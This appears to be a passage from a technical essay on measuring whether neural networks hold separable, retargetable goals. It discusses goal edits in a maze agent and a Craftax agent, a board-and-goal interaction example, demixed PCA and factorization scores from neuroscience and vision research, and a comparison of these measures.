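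They then set one activation in one of these channels to +5.5, and the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze, ignoring the cheese. To measure this, they took the probability of each correct step on the shortest path to the chosen square and computed the geometric mean,

$$P=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps. An agent that chose among its five actions at random would score 0.2.

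In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average per-step probability over all target squares was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the network would walk a ten-step path without a mistake about 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6%. This understates its success because the network can still arrive after a detour or a pause, but the control is clearly partial. Control also weakens for squares further from the route to the top right corner. At every distance, the edit raised the probability above that of the unedited network, which is the right baseline because the network already visits some squares without the edit.

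Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms for tracking cheese that they didn't find.

This comparison also shows why a small edit is not enough to identify a goal. Moving the cheese changes a few pixels of the input and changes the situation, but the goal stays the same. The edited activation may likewise make the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else. Another of their experiments also suggests this. They computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese, and subtracted it during later runs. The network then often behaved just as it does when the maze has no cheese.

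Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels a goal representation. That is fair if every possible goal is to reach some square, and within that range one goal can be partly exchanged for another. But nobody tried to make the network avoid the cheese or prefer long routes. The channels seem comparable to the target positions that the Sokoban network reads from its input, except that an experimenter can overwrite them inside the network.

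Two further results make the network look unlike a single search with a single target. First, its choice between the cheese and the corner depends on the straight-line distance to the cheese, even after accounting for the number of steps, which is all a good planner would consider. Second, adding and subtracting the same vector didn't have opposite effects. Subtracting the cheese vector made the network less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make it less likely to.

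### Redirecting reflexes

A researcher in the MATS programme, which trains people for work on AI safety, later tried to retarget an agent with a more varied task. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. It earns rewards for many achievements, some of which have prerequisites. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The researcher hoped the game would encourage long-range planning that could be redirected to other goals.

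The first attempt was to look for goals in the agent's activations. Linear probes could predict the agent's next achievement or the next item it would gather, but probes that read only the raw observation could too. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

The second attempt looked in the weights.

1. The researcher trained copies of the agent further, each with a single new reward, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water. A penalty kept the changes to the weights small.
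2. For each copy, the researcher ranked the weights by how much they had changed.
3. The researcher transplanted only the most-changed weights into the original agent and measured its score on the new reward.

Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy. Repeating the training with different random levels changed many of the same weights, whereas sets of weights chosen at random would have almost no overlap. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped with those for hunting skeletons. When the researcher transplanted the weights for two rewards together, the agent usually pursued both.

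On the smallest-edit measure, this agent should count as a strong optimiser. But the researcher found no sign of planning that could be redirected, and interprets the results as goal-specific reflexes whose strength the transplant adjusts. An edit that makes the agent gather coal might only strengthen the habits that already lead it to coal. Nearly all the new rewards were for things that are useful in the ordinary game, so the agent already had most of the skills. The measure therefore fails here, because a network can be easy to redirect among goals it has practised without containing any search. A better test would report $R$ for goals that require an unfamiliar combination of skills.

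*Trying to isolate objectives* describes a simpler attempt on a small agent, which failed. The author trained an agent on one reward, which gave weights $\theta_A$, and then on a second reward, which gave $\theta_B$. If the second round of training mainly changed the goal, then subtracting the change should produce an agent that avoids the second reward:

$$\theta^{*}=\theta_A-(\theta_B-\theta_A).$$

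The agent with these weights performed badly at everything. After some retraining on the first reward to restore its abilities, it still showed no tendency to avoid the second.

The author attributes the failure to the assumption that the opposite change in the weights produces the opposite goal. For example, suppose the second round of training raises a weight from 0 to 1, and the weight feeds a unit that makes the agent approach cows. Subtracting the change from the original weight gives −1, and the unit then outputs zero because negative results are replaced with zero. The agent becomes indifferent to cows instead of avoiding them. The one-way effects of the vectors in the maze network may have a similar cause.

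Further training also changes the agent's habits and its model of the environment, and these changes mix with any change to the goal. The author suggests training many copies on unrelated second rewards and averaging the changes, so that the irrelevant ones cancel out, but reports no test of this. The author ends by asking what an objective is, since some networks may be messy in Carlsmith's sense and have no explicit objective.

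### Two boards and two goals

Retargeting tests whether behaviour follows an edit. The second kind of measurement examines how the network combines the situation and the goal. Suppose a chess network receives a goal with each position, either to win pieces or to lose them. On board 1 a certain capture wins a rook, and on board 2 the same capture loses the queen. An experimenter records two units, X and Y.

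| Unit and board | Goal: win | Goal: lose | Difference between goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, board 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| X, board 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y, board 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Y, board 2 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

Statisticians separate such a table into an overall mean, an effect of the board, an effect of the goal, and an interaction, which is whatever remains:

$$x_{bg}=\mu+\alpha_b+\beta_g+\gamma_{bg}.$$

Both units have a mean of 2.5. For unit X, board 1 adds 0.5 and board 2 subtracts 0.5, while the goal of winning adds 1 and the goal of losing subtracts 1. Adding these effects to the mean gives all four of X's values, so the interaction is zero. For unit Y, the average is 2.5 for each board and each goal, so neither board nor goal has an effect on its own. All of Y's variation comes from the interaction, with $\gamma$ equal to +1.5 or −1.5.

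A good planner cannot look like unit X throughout, even if it divides cleanly into parts, because its output must contain interaction between the goal and the board. Suppose the values of unit X are a network's final preference for capturing, and the network captures whenever the value is above 2.5. When the goal is to win, it captures on both boards and so falls into the trap on board 2. In an additive output, the goal can only add the same bonus to a move on every board. A competent player needs a goal that raises the preference on one board and lowers it on the other, as in unit Y.

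Separation then has to be measured in the variables that come before the output. Let $m$ be +1 if the capture wins material and −1 if it loses material, and let $g$ be +1 for the goal of winning and −1 for the goal of losing. The values of unit Y are $2.5+1.5\,mg$. One network could compute $m$ from the board alone, store $g$ separately and multiply them at the end. An experimenter could then reverse its goal by reversing $g$. Another network could store the four outputs as a table. Both networks give the same outputs, so only their intermediate activations would show which one has a replaceable goal.

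One also has to specify which intermediate variables should be free of interaction. In the small game tree, the opponent's predicted reply to move A depends jointly on the board and the evaluation, even though the program completely separates search from evaluation. The variables to check are the facts about material and king safety, because they don't depend on the goal.

The measured interaction also depends on the scale. If the four numbers for unit X are log odds, the corresponding probabilities are 0.98, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.73. The goal now changes the probability by 0.10 on the first board and 0.22 on the second, so converting to probabilities has created an interaction.

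### Demixing a population of units

Neuroscientists face the same problem, because single neurons in the prefrontal cortex often respond to several features of a task at once. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, separate these features across a whole population of neurons. They first split the recorded activity $X$ into parts as in the equation above, one for each feature and one for each interaction. For each part $X_\phi$, they then look for two matrices that minimise

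$$\lVert X_\phi-F_\phi D_\phi X\rVert^2.$$

The decoder $D_\phi$ compresses the full activity into a few numbers, and the encoder $F_\phi$ uses those numbers to rebuild only the part that belongs to feature $\phi$. A decoder therefore has to respond only to its own feature.

The plan-and-value trick also works here. Suppose unit X has a partner whose values are 2 and 4 on board 1, and 1 and 3 on board 2. Half the sum of the two units is then 3 on board 1 and 2 on board 2 for either goal. Half their difference is 1 for winning and −1 for losing on both boards.

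Kobak and colleagues applied the method to four sets of recordings from monkeys and rats. One set covered 832 prefrontal neurons in monkeys that compared two vibrations and reported which was faster. The method separated the first vibration from the decision and kept almost as much of the variation as ordinary principal component analysis, which ignores the task. They also used the components to classify held-out trials and compared the accuracy with that on shuffled data to check that it was better than chance. In all four sets, the components were spread over the whole population, and a clustering algorithm found no groups of neurons that specialised in one of them. Variables can therefore be separable in brain activity even when no separate groups of neurons encode them.

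Interaction terms need careful interpretation because an interaction between two features can be a single meaningful variable. In one experiment, rats smelled an odour, chose the left or right water port, and received water if the choice matched the odour. The largest task-related components were interactions between odour and choice, and these distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials. In another experiment, an interaction turned out to be the position of a second stimulus, which the experimenters had not listed as a feature. In a chess network, the score of a position under the current goal would likewise appear as an interaction between board and goal, even though it might be a variable in its own right.

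The method also needs data for every combination of features, so each board would have to appear with each goal. Kobak and colleagues needed about 100 neurons for good results. The method fails if two features change the activity along the same directions, because it uses only linear decoders.

*The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* uses a design closer to boards and goals. It applies the method to recordings from three tasks and separates the effects of task, target location and their interaction.

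### A score for overlap

Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, reduce the overlap between two features to one number. Their subject is vision, where a network may have to represent an object's identity along with its pose, the lighting and the background. Factorization is the share of the variation caused by one feature that lies outside the directions used by the others:

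$$\text{factorization}=1-\frac{\mathrm{var}_{\text{feature, within the others' subspace}}}{\mathrm{var}_{\text{feature}}}.$$

They start with 100 scenes and make ten versions of each that differ only in the feature of interest. The variance across these versions, averaged over scenes, is the denominator. They then average the activations over the ten versions of each scene and find the main directions in which the averages differ, keeping enough to cover 90% of the variance. These directions form the others' subspace. A second version of the score avoids the 90% threshold by comparing the two covariance matrices:

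$$1-\frac{\mathrm{tr}(C_1^{\top}C_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(C_1^{\top}C_1)\,\mathrm{tr}(C_2^{\top}C_2)}}.$$

A separate score, invariance, is $1-\mathrm{var}_{\text{feature}}/\mathrm{var}_{\text{all}}$. It is high when a feature hardly affects the activations, so a network whose activations did not depend on its goal would score well on it.

The table gives the first factorization score for the goal in three made-up pairs of units. Each list of four numbers covers board 1 with the goal of winning and then losing, followed by board 2 with the goals in the same order.

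| First unit | Second unit | Factorization of the goal | Linear readout of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 1 | Half the difference |
| 4, 2, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.5 | The difference |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 1 | None |

In the second pair, changing the board moves the activations diagonally, and changing the goal moves them along the first unit's axis. These directions are 45° apart, so half of the goal's variance falls inside the board's subspace. Subtracting the second unit's activation from the first's still gives the goal exactly. Demixed principal component analysis would find this subtraction because it doesn't require perpendicular directions. Kobak and colleagues found that 38 of 277 pairs of directions for different features were clearly not perpendicular.

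The score is more misleading for the third pair. The first unit is pure interaction, so averaging over the two goals removes its variation, and the board's subspace contains only the second unit. The goal gets a perfect score although no linear readout can recover it. Anyone who applies this score to a planning network should also report the share of interaction.

In recordings from the monkey visual system, Lindsey and Issa found that factorization of object identity was higher in two areas than in a control with shuffled labels, and higher in the later area than in the earlier one. They also found that the final layers of trained image networks factorized every feature tested more than an untrained network did.

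They also tested whether factorization matters for reading out information. They rotated the average responses to different objects to overlap more with the variation caused by pose and background, while keeping the recordings' other statistics the same. A decoder then became much worse at identifying objects. This comes close to the third requirement, the link to what happens after a change, but the change affected only their decoder. In a planning network, the equivalent effect would be a change in its moves.

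### Comparing the measures

Three more candidate measures come from earlier studies: the normalized cut between clusters of units, mutual information, and the complexity of the map needed to align a network with an algorithm.

| Measure | What it counts | Baseline for chance | How it misleads | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest retargeting edit | Weights or activations that must change to redirect behaviour | Same-sized random edits, and a network retrained on the new goal | Practised reflexes need only small edits, and so does a false belief about where the cheese is | Maze network, Craftax agent |
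| Normalized cut | Connection strength that crosses cluster boundaries | Shuffled weights | Clusters also form in networks that memorise noise, and codes spread over shared units look inseparable | Image classifiers |
| Mutual information | Bits that activations carry about a value, an action or a level | A network with a shared trunk, or shuffled data | Information may be present and unused, and a search has to use scores | Policy and value networks for video games |
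| Map complexity | How flexible a map must be to fit a proposed algorithm | Untrained network | No rule says how to trade complexity against accuracy | Language models, small networks |
| Demixed components | Variation due to board, goal and interaction | Shuffled labels | A separate variable such as reward can appear as interaction | Monkey and rat brains |
| Factorization score | Variation from one feature that avoids the others' directions | Shuffled labels, untrained network | Pure interaction can score perfectly, and separable codes can score 0.5 | Image networks, monkey visual cortex |

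Only the retargeting studies measured how changing the goal affects behaviour, and nobody has shown that either of their networks searches. There is better evidence that Leela and the Sokoban network search. Researchers have edited plans and preferences in both, but didn't compare the results with a network trained for the new goal, so there is no value of $R$ for either.

The Sokoban design would be a practical way to combine these measures. An experimenter could train a network to solve levels under one of two instructions, such as taking the shortest route or keeping out of a marked corridor, and present every level with both. Demixed components would show at which layer the board and the instruction begin to interact. The experimenter could then swap the instruction component between two runs and check whether the agent takes the route that fits the new instruction, using levels where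 the two routes differ. Random swaps of the same size would provide the baseline, and comparison with networks trained on each instruction alone would show how much the swap reduces performance. However, training on two goals encourages a network to represent them separately from its planning, so a good score would not carry over to networks trained on only one.
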